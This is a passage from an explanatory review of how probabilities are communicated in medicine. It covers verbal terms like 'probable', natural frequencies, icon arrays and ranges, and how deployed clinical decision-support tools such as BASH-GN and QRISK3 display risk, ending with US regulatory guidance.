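| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% | None |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | Not reported | 40% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% | 20% |
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% | 10% (as "rarely") |

### Can there be a standard vocabulary?

The two reviews largely agree about the averages, but disagree because they emphasise different kinds of spread. The study averages for "probable" all fall within 8 percentage points, while individual answers run from 20% to 100%. The averages vary less because averaging removes most of the differences between people. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 people will usually land within about 4 points of the true average. A hospital that wants to define "probable" needs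 that average, but it doesn't show how an individual patient understood the word.

The individual ranges probably exaggerate the problem. They come from only four studies, and each range depends only on the two most extreme answers, so one careless participant can widen it a lot. Standard deviations are a fairer guide, but they can still show a lot of disagreement about one word. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020) tested the Dutch word for "common" on cancer patients. The average reading was 67.5%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of the patients were more than 20 points from the average.

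Andreadis and colleagues also go further than their data when they write that the studies give no assurance that patients will see a "common" outcome as more likely than a "rare" one. One person might read "rare" as 40% and another might read "common" as 30%, but both could still think that common things happen more often than rare ones. Hashim cites a study in which about 200 people ranked the terms in nearly the same order. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews found that individuals were consistent in their own interpretations but differed from one another, though it also cites studies that dispute the consistency within individuals.

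The case for five standard terms also has weaknesses. Hashim found only six eligible studies, generally of low quality, and four of them date from 1991 or earlier. Hashim counted a term as consistent if its numerical ranges overlapped across studies, but wide ranges overlap more easily. Hashim excluded terms with widely varying interpretations but kept "possible", despite listing it among the terms with wide interquartile ranges.

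One of the six studies, a 1990 British survey by Shaw and Dear, suggests that doctors and parents would use the same scale differently. On average, the 100 mothers surveyed put "possible" at 62%, while the 50 doctors and medical students put it at 46%. The mothers also put "unlikely" higher than the doctors did (27% against 16%) and "likely" lower (66% against 77%).

A standard vocabulary therefore looks workable for writers, but it can't ensure that every reader takes the intended number from a word. The two reviews give similar practical advice, because Hashim also recommends stating the number alongside the word, as in "20 out of 100 patients".

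### Official definitions and small risks

In 1998, the European Commission tried a standard vocabulary for drug leaflets. It defined a "common" side effect as one that affects 1% to 10% of people, and a "rare" one as affecting 0.01% to 0.1%. Lay readers took the words to mean much higher frequencies, on average 59% for "common" and 10% for "rare".

Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomised trials in which participants read a short leaflet giving the frequency of a drug's side effects in either words or numbers, then estimated the risk. Those who read "common" gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher than those who read the number, and for "rare" the gap was about 10 points. People who read numbers also overestimated the risk, by an average of 2 to 20 points depending on the group, and between 9% and 50% of them gave the correct probability.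 They also said they would be more willing to take the drug than people who read words, so the choice between words and numbers could affect treatment.

Two British research groups ran all ten trials, and all ten used the Commission's terms. The results show that words can inflate perceived risk when their official definitions conflict with ordinary usage, but not that they always do. A leaflet that used "common" for a 60% risk would have matched what most people took the word to mean.

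Small risks are harder to describe because ordinary language may not have a word for them. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients took "almost never" to mean 9.9% and "rarely" to mean 7.5%. Hashim's lowest term, "very unlikely", stands for 10%. A tool that reports a negative result in words can therefore overstate the risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, 0.6% of the unflagged patients had a bleed. A report that said "bleed unlikely" would suggest a risk of about 18% to the average lay reader, thirty times the actual figure.

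### Context and prior belief

The same phrase can also mean different things in different contexts. Shou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating certainty via verbal probability phrases*, ran a randomised experiment comparing phrases in health contexts with phrases given no context. Context changed how participants interpreted both phrases expressing certainty and phrases expressing uncertainty, mainly because of their prior beliefs. When participants were uncertain, those who relied more on experts were less influenced by those beliefs. Phrases that refute a possibility, such as "it is doubtful that this is cancer", may also reassure people more than phrases that affirm a small possibility.

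Severity seems to matter less. Andreadis and colleagues found that participants read "rare" as 10% on average for a severe event and 14% for a mild one, with overlapping confidence intervals. Context effects may also be weaker among health professionals. Hashim cites a study in which the clinical context did not change how they interpreted the terms.

Readers can reasonably interpret "probable" in light of their prior beliefs, but they can't tell from the word which information the tool has already used. If a tool has taken a patient's age into account in reaching "probable pneumonia", a doctor who discounts the result because the patient is young counts age twice. The same can happen with "70%", but the doctor at least knows what probability they are adjusting.

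### Adding the number

Vromans and colleagues tested the combination of words and numbers on 141 people who had or had survived cancer. Each participant imagined being offered chemotherapy for colon cancer and estimated their own chance of four side effects. Half saw only words, and half saw words with numbers:

| Description | Average estimate, word only | Average estimate, word and number |
|---|---|---|
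| "Common" (10 out of 100) | 67.5% | 33.6% |
| "Very common" (40 out of 100) | 74.9% | 53.7% |

Adding the number halved the average estimate for "common", but it was still more than three times the stated risk. The word may have raised the estimate. The experiment can't confirm this because no group saw the number alone, and some participants may have had reasons to think their own risk was above average. Büchter and colleagues found one trial that compared a number alone with a number and a word together. Adding the word appeared to weaken the number's effect on how likely the side effect seemed and on the decision, but they made this comparison after seeing the data.

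The Dutch experiment also varied whether the risk applied to people in general or to a group that matched the participant, such as men aged 65 to 69 with advanced colon cancer. In the word-only group, matching raised the average estimate for "common" from 65% to 70%, and for "very common" from 71% to 79%. When participants also saw the number, matching made almost no difference. Decision-support tools produce estimates for individual patients, which is another reason for them to show the number.

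Defining the words in a separate key is of limited use because, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities*, people often ignore such guidelines. In an experiment with 924 people, they tested four ways of presenting the numerical definitions used by US intelligence agencies, including placing them in brackets after each phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, object that attaching a range to a word doesn't remove its imprecision. If the tool has calculated 78% and the report gives only "probable (60–80%)", the reader still loses information they might have used.

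### Radiology and pathology reports

Radiologists and pathologists use probability words in their reports to other doctors every day. *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* cites a finding that 35% of surgical pathology reports contain some expression of uncertainty.

On average, referring doctors seem to read the phrases much as radiologists intend. *Are We Speaking the Same Language?* found that radiologists and emergency physicians shared an understanding of 17 out of 18 phrases. The exception was "compatible with", which meant a higher probability to the radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging's *How is terminology between radiologists and primary care providers interpreted?* describes a survey of ten terms for possible metastatic cancer, in which most radiologists and primary care providers also agreed. At a cancer centre, *Communication in radiology*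 found that radiologists gave "suggestive of" an average certainty score of 7.8 and referring physicians 7.6, despite wide variation between individuals. As with patients, agreement between group averages doesn't guarantee that a given radiologist and a given surgeon understand each other.

Even if everyone agrees on what a phrase means, a writer may use it for findings that are more or less likely than it implies. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested this with 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital, each paired with a report on a CT scan of the same patient. They used a survey of radiologists to represent each phrase as a spread of probabilities. According to MIT News, "may represent" became a broad curve centred on 50%. The researchers then checked how often the CT report confirmed the X-ray finding. Radiologists were generally overconfident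 when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly".

The pattern varied by condition and by radiologist. For oedema, the analysis suggested replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". This change would have improved calibration on reports held back for testing, but nobody has shown that radiologists can make it. The CT reports were an imperfect standard, since they also contain hedged phrases, and a language model extracted the findings from both sets of reports.

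Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, sorted 983 CT reports from a Bangkok hospital by the wording of their conclusions and compared them with the patients' final diagnoses. Appendicitis was present in 0.8% of patients with negative reports, 35.5% of those with indeterminate reports and 95.2% of those with positive reports. The researchers counted "probable" as indeterminate and "likely" as positive, although Hashim treats the two words as interchangeable.

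They also tried a lexicon that assigns each word based on scan findings, such as the width of the appendix and inflammation around it. Depending on the width cut-off, 70% or 76% of patients in the "probable" category had appendicitis, which is close to what people understand by the word. In the "possible" category, only 12.5% or 19% did, less than half the rate the surveys would suggest.

Two radiologists then reread the 152 indeterminate reports without looking at the scans, and judged that 33 of them meant "negative". Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. After that rereading, the 33 were counted in the negative group, in which only 16 of 512 patients had an operation, so vague wording can't have caused many operations in this hospital. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues suggest that it may have led to unnecessary surgery, since 61% of the patients whose reports remained indeterminate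 had an operation, but nearly half of those patients had appendicitis.

There is better evidence that wording affects follow-up tests. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* cites a study in which the likelihood of further imaging was 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after "benign cyst". The paper itself describes training that moved radiologists towards more definite phrases. More definite reports may prevent unnecessary scans, but they are an improvement only if the radiologists are right as often as the new phrases imply.

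Without agreed definitions, diagnoses worded with different levels of confidence may be about equally accurate. In reports on lymph node samples from dogs and cats, *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms* found that "probable" diagnoses were correct in 33 of 43 cases and "possible" ones in 13 of 15. The numbers are small and the difference could easily be chance, but "possible" diagnoses should have been correct much less often.

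Radiology has standard lexicons for some diseases, such as BI-RADS for breast imaging, which link findings to graded categories. The American College of Radiology has also advocated standard terms for certainty in general. At the cancer centre, 86% of referring physicians welcomed a standard lexicon, while about a third of radiologists had reservations or opposed it. The number of levels is also in dispute. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues favour three (below 10%, 10–90% and above 90%) because readers vary widely in how they interpret the middle levels of five-point scales. Three levels are easier to apply consistently, but a middle category of 10–90% is too wide to settle most treatment decisions.

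### A tool that prints "probable pneumonia"

Suppose the tool's calibrated probability is 70%. "Probable" is then the right word on average, but one doctor may read it as 60% and another as 80%. Whether this matters depends on the decision. If treatment is worthwhile above 20%, both doctors will treat. But if a further test is worthwhile at any probability up to 70%, as in the earlier example of testing and treatment thresholds, the first doctor will order the test and the second will treat at once, even though they agree on the harms and benefits.

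Printing "probable pneumonia (70 out of 100 similar patients)" would remove most of that difference with almost no extra work, since the software already has the number. If the developers keep the word, they should assign it by a fixed rule and not alternate between "probable" and "likely" for variety, because some readers think the two words mean different levels of probability. The hospital can then check the label's calibration as it would check a number's. For a patient whose risk is 1%, the tool should give the number, because most readers would take "unlikely" to mean a much higher risk.

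## Experiments on percentages, frequencies, pictures and ranges

A diagnostic tool can show a number as a percentage, a count of people, a picture or a range. Researchers have compared these formats since the 1970s, but nearly all their experiments used statistics compiled by people, such as the accuracy of mammograms or the side effects of a drug, rather than AI output. Findings for clinicians may not hold for patients and other lay people, or the reverse, because the clinicians usually had to work out what a test result meant, while the lay people read a risk that someone had already calculated.

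### What clinicians make of a positive result

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 Harvard medical students, residents and senior doctors one question. NEJM's *“Numbers Traps” in Clinical Practice* repeats it: if a disease has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, what is the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease? Eleven of the 60 (18%) gave the correct answer, which is about 2%. In a group of 1,000, the test should flag the one person who is ill and about 50 of the 999 who aren't, so about 1 in 51 positive results is correct.

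Manrai and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014. Their participants included 24 senior doctors and 26 residents, according to the emergency medicine site Sinai EM. Greenspun (2015) reports in *Medicine’s Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* that 14 of the 61 participants (23%) were right and 27 answered 95%.

Some of those 27 may have misread the question. A doctor who took "false positive rate" to mean the share of positive results that are wrong (the false discovery rate) would correctly conclude that the other 95% are right. The question also leaves out the test's sensitivity, so the reader must assume that the test detects everyone who has the disease.

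Doctors also struggle when the question gives them all the numbers they need. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* works through a breast cancer screening problem adapted from a study by David Eddy. One per cent of the women have cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors put it at 70–80%. They seem to have confused this probability with the test's sensitivity. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes the same confusion in later work by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, where clinicians who received the information as percentages were right only 10% of the time.

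### Counting patients

A natural frequency states a probability as a count of people, such as 45 of 140 flagged patients. In 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed that people solve these problems more often when the information comes as counts. Here is the head scan example in percentages:

*5% of patients have a bleed. The tool flags 90% of patients with a bleed and 10% of patients without one. What is the probability that a flagged patient has a bleed?*

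And here it is in natural frequencies:

*Of 1,000 patients, 50 have a bleed, and the tool flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 patients without a bleed. How many of the flagged patients have a bleed?*

The first version requires the reader to calculate (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95). The second requires 45 ÷ (45 + 95). Both give 32%, but the counts in the second version already include prevalence. They do so only if they all come from the same 1,000 patients. "The tool flags 90 of every 100 patients with a bleed and 10 of every 100 without" also uses counts, but the reader still has to factor in prevalence.

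Researchers accept that using counts helps but disagree about why. Some argue that human minds evolved to handle counts, while others think counts simply make it easier to see that the 45 patients are part of the 140.

In the 1995 experiments, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 46%. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer later found a rise from 10% to 46% among doctors. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, set out to combine twenty years of such research, and their finished meta-analysis found much lower rates, with 4% correct using probabilities and 24% using natural frequencies. That is a sixfold improvement, but about three-quarters of people still failed. In a paper in Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues' *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), Weber, Binder and Krauss attribute these failures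 to "frequency phobia", meaning that many people convert the counts back into the more familiar probabilities and then get stuck.

Natural frequencies have also done better than odds, the format used in many medical textbooks. In the scan example, the odds of a bleed before the scan are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag is nine times as likely in a patient with a bleed as in one without (90% against 10%), and this figure is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 19, which is a probability of 9 in 28, or 32% again. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which medical and psychology students tried both methods. They were right 36.2% of the time with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds. The advantage was smaller among students who had never seen such problems, and it wasn't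 apparent among the psychology students, so training may account for some of it. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reports that it can also help to draw the counts as a tree, with the 1,000 patients branching into 50 and 950 and then into flagged and unflagged.

A decision-support tool could spare doctors the calculation by displaying the result, such as "45 of 140 flagged patients had a bleed." The developers would need to know the local prevalence, but leaving doctors to estimate it may be worse. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) surveyed 414 doctors in Istanbul about several cases. For breast cancer, their median estimate before any test was 10%, while the evidence pointed to 0.2%. If a test had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a doctor who started from 10% and calculated correctly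 would put the chance of cancer after a positive result at 50%. Starting from 0.2%, it would be just under 2%. Natural frequencies make this calculation easier but don't correct the starting estimate. An earlier US survey, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, found that residents, senior doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all overestimated the probability of disease before and after testing.

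### How lay people read a single probability

The main synthesis for patients and the public is Making Numbers Meaningful, a set of reviews that draws on 316 articles about communicating health probabilities. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) explains that the review team left out studies of professional audiences. The team's review of problems like the scan question was still in preparation.

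The reviewers group experiments by the reader's task. In a "point" task, the reader looks at one probability, such as the chance of a side effect. In a "difference" task, they compare probabilities, such as the chance of a stroke with and without a drug. Other tasks involve trends over time or weighing several risks and benefits together. The reviewers also separate outcomes such as recall, perceived risk and intended behaviour, because a format can improve one without improving another. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for everything.

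Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) cover single probabilities in two papers. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* is about what readers can recall, compare and calculate, and *Part 2* is about their perceptions, intentions, trust and preferences. The researchers count each comparison of two formats on one outcome as a finding, and grade the evidence by how credible and consistent the findings are. A "strong" grade can rest on just two findings, and it doesn't mean the effect is large.

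The table gives their grades for three much-studied choices. An icon array is a grid of symbols, such as 100 figures with 32 coloured in.

| Format | Effect on lay readers | Evidence (findings) |
|---|---|---|
| "1 in X" instead of a percentage or "X in 100" | Chance seems larger | Strong (22) |
| | Stronger intention to act | Moderate (3) |
| | Harder to pick the larger of several chances than with "X in 100" | Weak (4) |
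| Full icon array instead of a number | Chance seems smaller | Strong (12) |
| Full icon array added to "X in 100" | No change in perceived chance or worry | Strong (10) |
| | May be easier to pick the larger of two chances | Weak (10) |
| Icons for affected people only, instead of a number | Chance seems larger | Strong (4) |
| Chance of success instead of failure | Success seems more likely | Strong (11) |
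| | Stronger intention to choose the treatment | Strong (3) |
| Chance of harm instead of no harm | Harm seems more likely | Moderate (10) |
| | Weaker intention to choose the treatment | Strong (3) |
| Either framing | Effect on actual behaviour unclear | Insufficient (1) |

The "1 in X" effect matters for small risks. In the scan example, 5 of 860 unflagged patients have a bleed. A report could give this as 0.6% or "1 in 172", and "1 in 172" would probably worry patients more. Sixteen of the 22 findings showed the effect in at least some conditions. A later experiment, *From numerical to empathy* (2025), found that "1 in X" led people to overestimate small probabilities but underestimate large ones, so the format may not always make a risk seem bigger. The claim that the format makes chances hard to compare has less support. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker state it without qualification, but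 their team's review grades the evidence as weak. Two experiments found that people compared "X in 100" rates more easily, and two found no difference.

The "strong" grade for icon arrays looks generous, because Ancker and colleagues list five findings in which an array made the chance seem smaller than a number did and five in which it made no difference. There is better evidence that leaving out the unaffected people exaggerates a risk. In five high-credibility findings, readers perceived a larger chance from a graphic of affected people alone than from one that included everyone, and none showed the reverse. A tool that draws an array should therefore show all 100 figures. Human figures are also easier to remember than blocks, and grouping the coloured ones makes it easier to see which of several chances is largest.

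Framing means describing the same probability by its good or bad side. For example, a flagged patient can be told they have a 32% chance of a bleed or a 68% chance of a false alarm. All 11 findings on positive events, such as a vaccine working, went the same way. For negative events, four findings showed that stating the harm directly made it seem more likely, and four showed no effect on perception. There is moderate evidence that framing also changes risky choices. People are more likely to gamble on saving everyone when outcomes are given as deaths, and tend to take the certain option when outcomes are given as survivors.

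Percentages and "X in 100" seem interchangeable for most purposes. The reviewers found no difference in perceived risk and graded this evidence strong. Two newer studies found differences in opposite directions. In three of four scenarios in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), people thought side effects were more likely after reading frequencies than after reading percentages. In the 2025 experiment on "1 in X", percentages made small probabilities seem larger than "X in 100" did. Participants in the side-effect study also estimated their own risk to be well above the stated risk, whatever the format. The answer scale may explain part of this gap, because it accepted only whole percentages and two of the stated risks were 0.1% and 0.01%.

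Both papers take their evidence on decimal places from one large experiment by Witteman and colleagues. In it, people remembered whole percentages best, and trust was highest with one decimal place or none. A patient will probably be better served by 32% than by 31.74%.

### Comparing two probabilities

A test result also changes a probability, and a report can describe the change in absolute or relative terms. In the scan example, a flag raises the chance of a bleed from 5% to 32%, an increase of 27 percentage points, or more than sixfold.

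*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that relative figures like "sixfold" make an effect seem larger than absolute figures do. Relative figures also have more influence on what people intend to do. The companion paper, *Part 1*, found weak evidence that people work out the actual difference more accurately from a pair of percentages than from a relative reduction.

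There is strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from "25 in 100" and "5 in 100" than from percentages or from "1 in 4" and "1 in 20", and that adding a graphic helps. But Benda and colleagues advise against making readers calculate. If the change matters, the report should state both probabilities and the difference between them.

### Ranges, worry and trust

A tool can also show that its number is uncertain, for example by printing "31% (10 to 60%)". There is much less research on this. Neither of the two reviews of difference tasks found any comparisons of ways to show uncertainty, so the evidence comes from people reading one probability at a time.

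Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence, based on three results, that ranges make questions about a probability harder to answer. In the most credible result, people who saw a single percentage had to report it, while people who saw a range had to report its maximum. Reporting a maximum is harder in itself, so the result may be poor evidence of whether people understood the range. In another, the graphics being compared differed in several ways besides whether they showed uncertainty. The third, from a smaller study, showed no effect on recall.

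Ranges can be expected to cause worry because people tend to dislike unknown odds, which psychologists call ambiguity aversion. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns of red and black balls, one with 50 of each and the other with 100 in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, although red and black can't both be less likely in the second. A patient with the same aversion might prefer a treatment with a 60% success rate to one with a rate "between 40 and 80%", even if 60% is the best estimate for both. The width of the range shouldn't matter to someone who has to decide now and wants the best average outcome.

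Ancker and colleagues compared 12 findings from experiments on how showing uncertainty affects the way people perceive a health risk. In five, a range or other display of uncertainty made the risk seem larger or more worrying than a single number did, and the other seven showed no difference. The reviewers call this evidence inconsistent and grade it insufficient. But none of the findings showed that uncertainty made a risk seem smaller, so the most likely effect is a modest increase in perceived risk for some people and no change for others. The width of the range may also matter, because in one experiment a wide confidence interval made the risk seem larger and a narrow one didn't.

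Adding a sentence such as "we cannot predict the future of any one person" made no difference in three findings. The review grades these findings as moderate evidence in one place and weak in another, which shows how much the grades depend on judgement.

The largest experiments on trust used facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, not personal health. In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed when the researchers stated that a figure was uncertain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came from verbal statements of uncertainty rather than numerical ranges. A patient waiting for a diagnosis has more at stake than a reader of a news site, though, and may react more strongly.

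There are too few health studies to settle the matter. Ancker and colleagues identified five findings on trust. The clearest comes from the experiment on interval width, in which only the wide interval reduced credibility. That reaction is reasonable, since an estimate of "10 to 60%" deserves less confidence than one of "29 to 33%". A display that lowered trust equally for both would be a greater concern.

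The choice of units may also change how uncertain a range feels. University of Colorado Boulder's *How numbers can trick your brain* (2026) gives the example of a shop that expects to sell between 30 and 40 twelve-packs of soda. Counted in cans, the same range spans 120 and can feel much less certain. The medical equivalent would be changing "10 to 60 in 100" to "100 to 600 in 1,000". The research behind the soda example isn't medical, but keeping to one denominator has no downside.

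### What people prefer

The review of probability words by Andreadis and colleagues (2021) found that most participants preferred numbers to words in 10 of 12 samples. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence on preferences between numbers and words as moderate. Eight of their 13 findings favoured numbers, with or without words, three showed no difference and two favoured words. They describe the evidence on preferences as weak in their abstract, but there they are assessing numbers, words and graphics together. Both reviews suggest that most people want a number, though a substantial minority may not.

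Findings conflict on whether people prefer percentages or "1 in X", and on whether they prefer numbers or pictures. For differences between probabilities, people tend to prefer bar charts to icon arrays, and graphics with number labels to those without.

Researchers have rarely asked whether people want to see uncertainty. In one study, participants preferred several new designs without confidence intervals to an existing cancer report that had them, but the new designs also differed from the report in many other ways. In another, people preferred a chart of best-case, typical and worst-case survival to a numerical description of median survival. That chart showed how survival varies between patients, not how uncertain the estimate was.

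Developers who ask patients only which display they like won't learn which one they read correctly, because people don't always understand their preferred format best. In one experiment that Benda and colleagues describe, participants were better at picking the treatment with the largest effect from icon arrays or pie charts than from bar charts, the format people tend to prefer. This may be because the bar charts contained more elements. A second experiment found no difference between icon arrays and bar charts.

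## What deployed tools show their users

Most decision-support tools in use offer few of the formats that did well in those experiments. A doctor typically sees little more than a percentage, often with a label such as "low risk". Gray, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined papers on 130 tools to find out what each displays. They posted the review as a preprint in December 2024 and do not seem to have published it in a journal.

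### A survey of 130 tools

Gray and colleagues searched three databases for papers published up to the end of March 2024. They screened 3,359 titles and abstracts and read 350 papers in full. They counted a tool as deployed if clinicians were using it, someone had validated it in practice, or its authors had made it public. The last condition lets in web calculators that may have few users. Even so, the reviewers rejected 108 papers because their tools met none of these conditions.

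They also defined AI broadly, to include any method that learns from data. The most common method, used in 38 tools, was logistic regression, a statistical technique much older than modern AI. Neural networks were used in 12. Only 34 tools gave a diagnosis. Another 47 estimated the risk of a condition or event, and 24 predicted how patients would do after treatment.

Of the 130 tools, 96 displayed a number, usually a probability, and 64 displayed a category such as "high risk", including 33 that displayed both. Gray and colleagues count 90 tools as expressing some uncertainty, but 68 of these gave only a plain statement such as "risk of X = 70%". The other 22 (17% of all the tools) did more. The reviewers cite six tools that put a confidence interval around a probability or score and six that used natural frequencies, such as a chlamydia tool that displays "in a group of 1000 people like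 me, 30 will have chlamydia".

Many displays use colour, but its meaning varies between tools. In one risk calculator green means a low risk, while in another tool a greener result means a smaller expected error. A doctor who moved from the first to the second could mistake a confident prediction of a bad outcome for a low risk.

The true share of tools that express uncertainty could be lower than 90 in 130, because the search in at least two of the databases required the word "risk" or "uncertainty", which favours tools that report a risk. It could also be higher, because the remaining 40 include some tools whose papers didn't describe the output clearly.

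Tests of these displays are even rarer. Gray and colleagues found only one tool whose developers had tested its uncertainty output. The tool can answer "unsure", and the developers checked whether this reduced missed cases. That check is useful, but by itself it doesn't show what doctors do when they read "unsure".

### A result of "30.9%, low risk"

Gray and colleagues illustrate the typical display with BASH-GN, an online questionnaire for obstructive sleep apnoea, a condition in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. They entered the details of a 54-year-old woman who weighed 90 kg, was 1.56 m tall, had high blood pressure and snored as loudly as people talk. The tool displayed a result of 30.9% and the label "low risk".

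A reader could take this to mean that 31% of similar patients have sleep apnoea on at least some nights, or that this patient has it on 31% of nights or for 31% of the time she is asleep. To convey the first meaning, the reviewers suggest saying that out of 100 similar patients, 31 will have sleep apnoea on at least some nights.

That wording is clearer but still not quite right, because the model predicts moderate or severe apnoea. *BASH-GN* (Huo, Quan and colleagues, 2022) defines this as at least 15 episodes of stopped or shallow breathing per hour, so people with mild apnoea (5 to 15 episodes) count as low risk. If the model is well calibrated, the sentence should be "Of 100 people who gave these answers, about 31 have moderate or severe sleep apnoea." If reviewers studying the display could misread the percentage, a busy doctor could too.

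The reviewers list the woman's neck circumference as 24 cm, which would be small for a schoolchild and is hardly plausible for an adult of her weight. This may be an error in their write-up. But if they did enter 24 cm, the tool gave an answer to one decimal place for a patient unlike almost anyone in its training data, when abstaining would have been better.

The label "low risk" depends on a cut-off of 42.7%, which Huo and colleagues chose because it maximised the product of sensitivity and specificity. Almost half of the people in their two test groups had moderate or severe apnoea, so a risk of 31% was below average. Their figures imply that 22% of the people labelled low risk in one group, and 29% in the other, had the condition.

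Doctors would use the questionnaire to decide who needs an overnight sleep study. Using 42.7% as the threshold for that decision implies that finding a case is worth only about 1.3 times the burden of an unnecessary study. That ratio is a by-product of the statistics rather than a judgement about patients. At the four-to-one ratio in the earlier treatment example, the threshold would be 20%, and this woman should have the study.

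### QRISK3

QRISK3 avoids most of this ambiguity. It uses 21 pieces of information to estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Someone at 12% would see the percentage, an icon array, and a sentence saying that in a crowd of 100 people with the same risk factors, 12 are likely to have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The sentence makes clear who the 100 people are, what might happen to them and by when.

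The display also gives the ratio of the patient's risk to that of a healthy person of the same age, sex and ethnicity. This relative figure may make the risk look larger.

QRISK's developers state on its website that the score is the average risk of people with the same risk factors. Gray and colleagues worry that counts of similar people draw attention to a population average when the doctor has to decide about one patient, but it would be misleading to hide that the score is an average.

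A clear display can still show an inaccurate risk estimate. NICE, which issues treatment guidelines for the health service in England, warns that such calculators may underestimate risk in people treated for HIV, people who have recently stopped smoking and several other groups. It also notes that QRISK3 can overestimate risk if the user leaves fields blank. The icon array would look equally precise in all these cases, and Gray and colleagues do not describe an interval around the result.

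### What a risk label hides

Gray and colleagues found 51 tools that sorted patients into risk levels. Only 35 papers explained how the developers had turned a result into a category. In 17 of these the cut-off was arbitrary, and in 11 the developers had optimised a statistic, as Huo and colleagues did. The table sets two tools from the review beside QRISK3, for which the cut-off comes from NICE:

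| Tool | What the percentage refers to | Cut-off | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASH-GN | Moderate or severe sleep apnoea | 42.7% | Balance of sensitivity and specificity |
| Tool by Sun and colleagues | A medical event | 50% for medium risk, above 75% for high | Arbitrary |
| QRISK3 | Heart attack or stroke within ten years | 10% | Guideline on offering statins |

A 31% probability counts as low in BASH-GN, yet in QRISK3 it is about three times the level at which NICE recommends offering a statin. Such differences can be reasonable. Severe side effects from statins are extremely rare, so treatment can be worthwhile at a fairly low risk. But someone who sees only the words "low risk" can't tell whether anybody weighed harms and benefits when setting the cut-off, or how far below it the patient is.

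Cut-offs also change. In 2014 NICE lowered its risk cut-off for statins from 20% to 10%, which made about 4.5 million more people eligible. A person with a 15% risk became eligible without any change in their health. A doctor who sees the percentage can tell why the category changed, but 31 of the tools that Gray and colleagues reviewed show users only the category.

NICE also allows some flexibility around its cut-off. It advises doctors not to rule out a statin just because the score is below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for one or there is reason to think the score is too low. A label on a screen would be more rigid by itself, but it could include the same advice in a sentence.

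### Imaging products and language models

The survey doesn't cover much of today's medical AI. At least two of the three database searches excluded papers that mentioned images or imaging, and all three ended in April 2024, before language-model assistants had spread widely among doctors. There seems to be no comparable count for imaging tools or language-model assistants. RAPID ICH, the head-scan product used at the Danish hospital, shows no probability, but it may not be typical.

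*CURE-AI*, a proposed framework for designing clinical AI, says current systems often rely on probabilities, confidence intervals, error bars and heatmaps. Intervals are probably rarer than that list suggests, judging by the earlier survey. *CURE-AI* mainly criticizes these displays for being static while information about a patient keeps arriving. A 31% risk calculated in the morning may be out of date once the afternoon's blood results are in, so the screen should also show when the risk was calculated and what data was used.

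A language-model assistant usually answers in prose, and a word such as "likely" may not be based on a calculated probability. Gray and colleagues argue that such tools should express their confidence so that users know when to consult other sources or an expert. This would help only if the stated confidence were accurate.

### What regulators require

US and EU rules don't generally require developers to show how uncertain one patient's result is.

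In the US, what a tool shows its users depends largely on whether the law treats the software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software is not a device if it works from ordinary medical information and not from images or signals, makes recommendations to a health professional, and lets that professional independently review the basis for them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in its final, nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

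According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the software, including study results and any groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable. The output should also point out gaps in the individual patient's data. In one example, software that tracks the daily steps of patients with chronic lung disease reports how many days of data are missing. Missing data is one source of uncertainty about the patient, but the recommendations don't include a confidence score or an interval. The FDA also wants developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the user.

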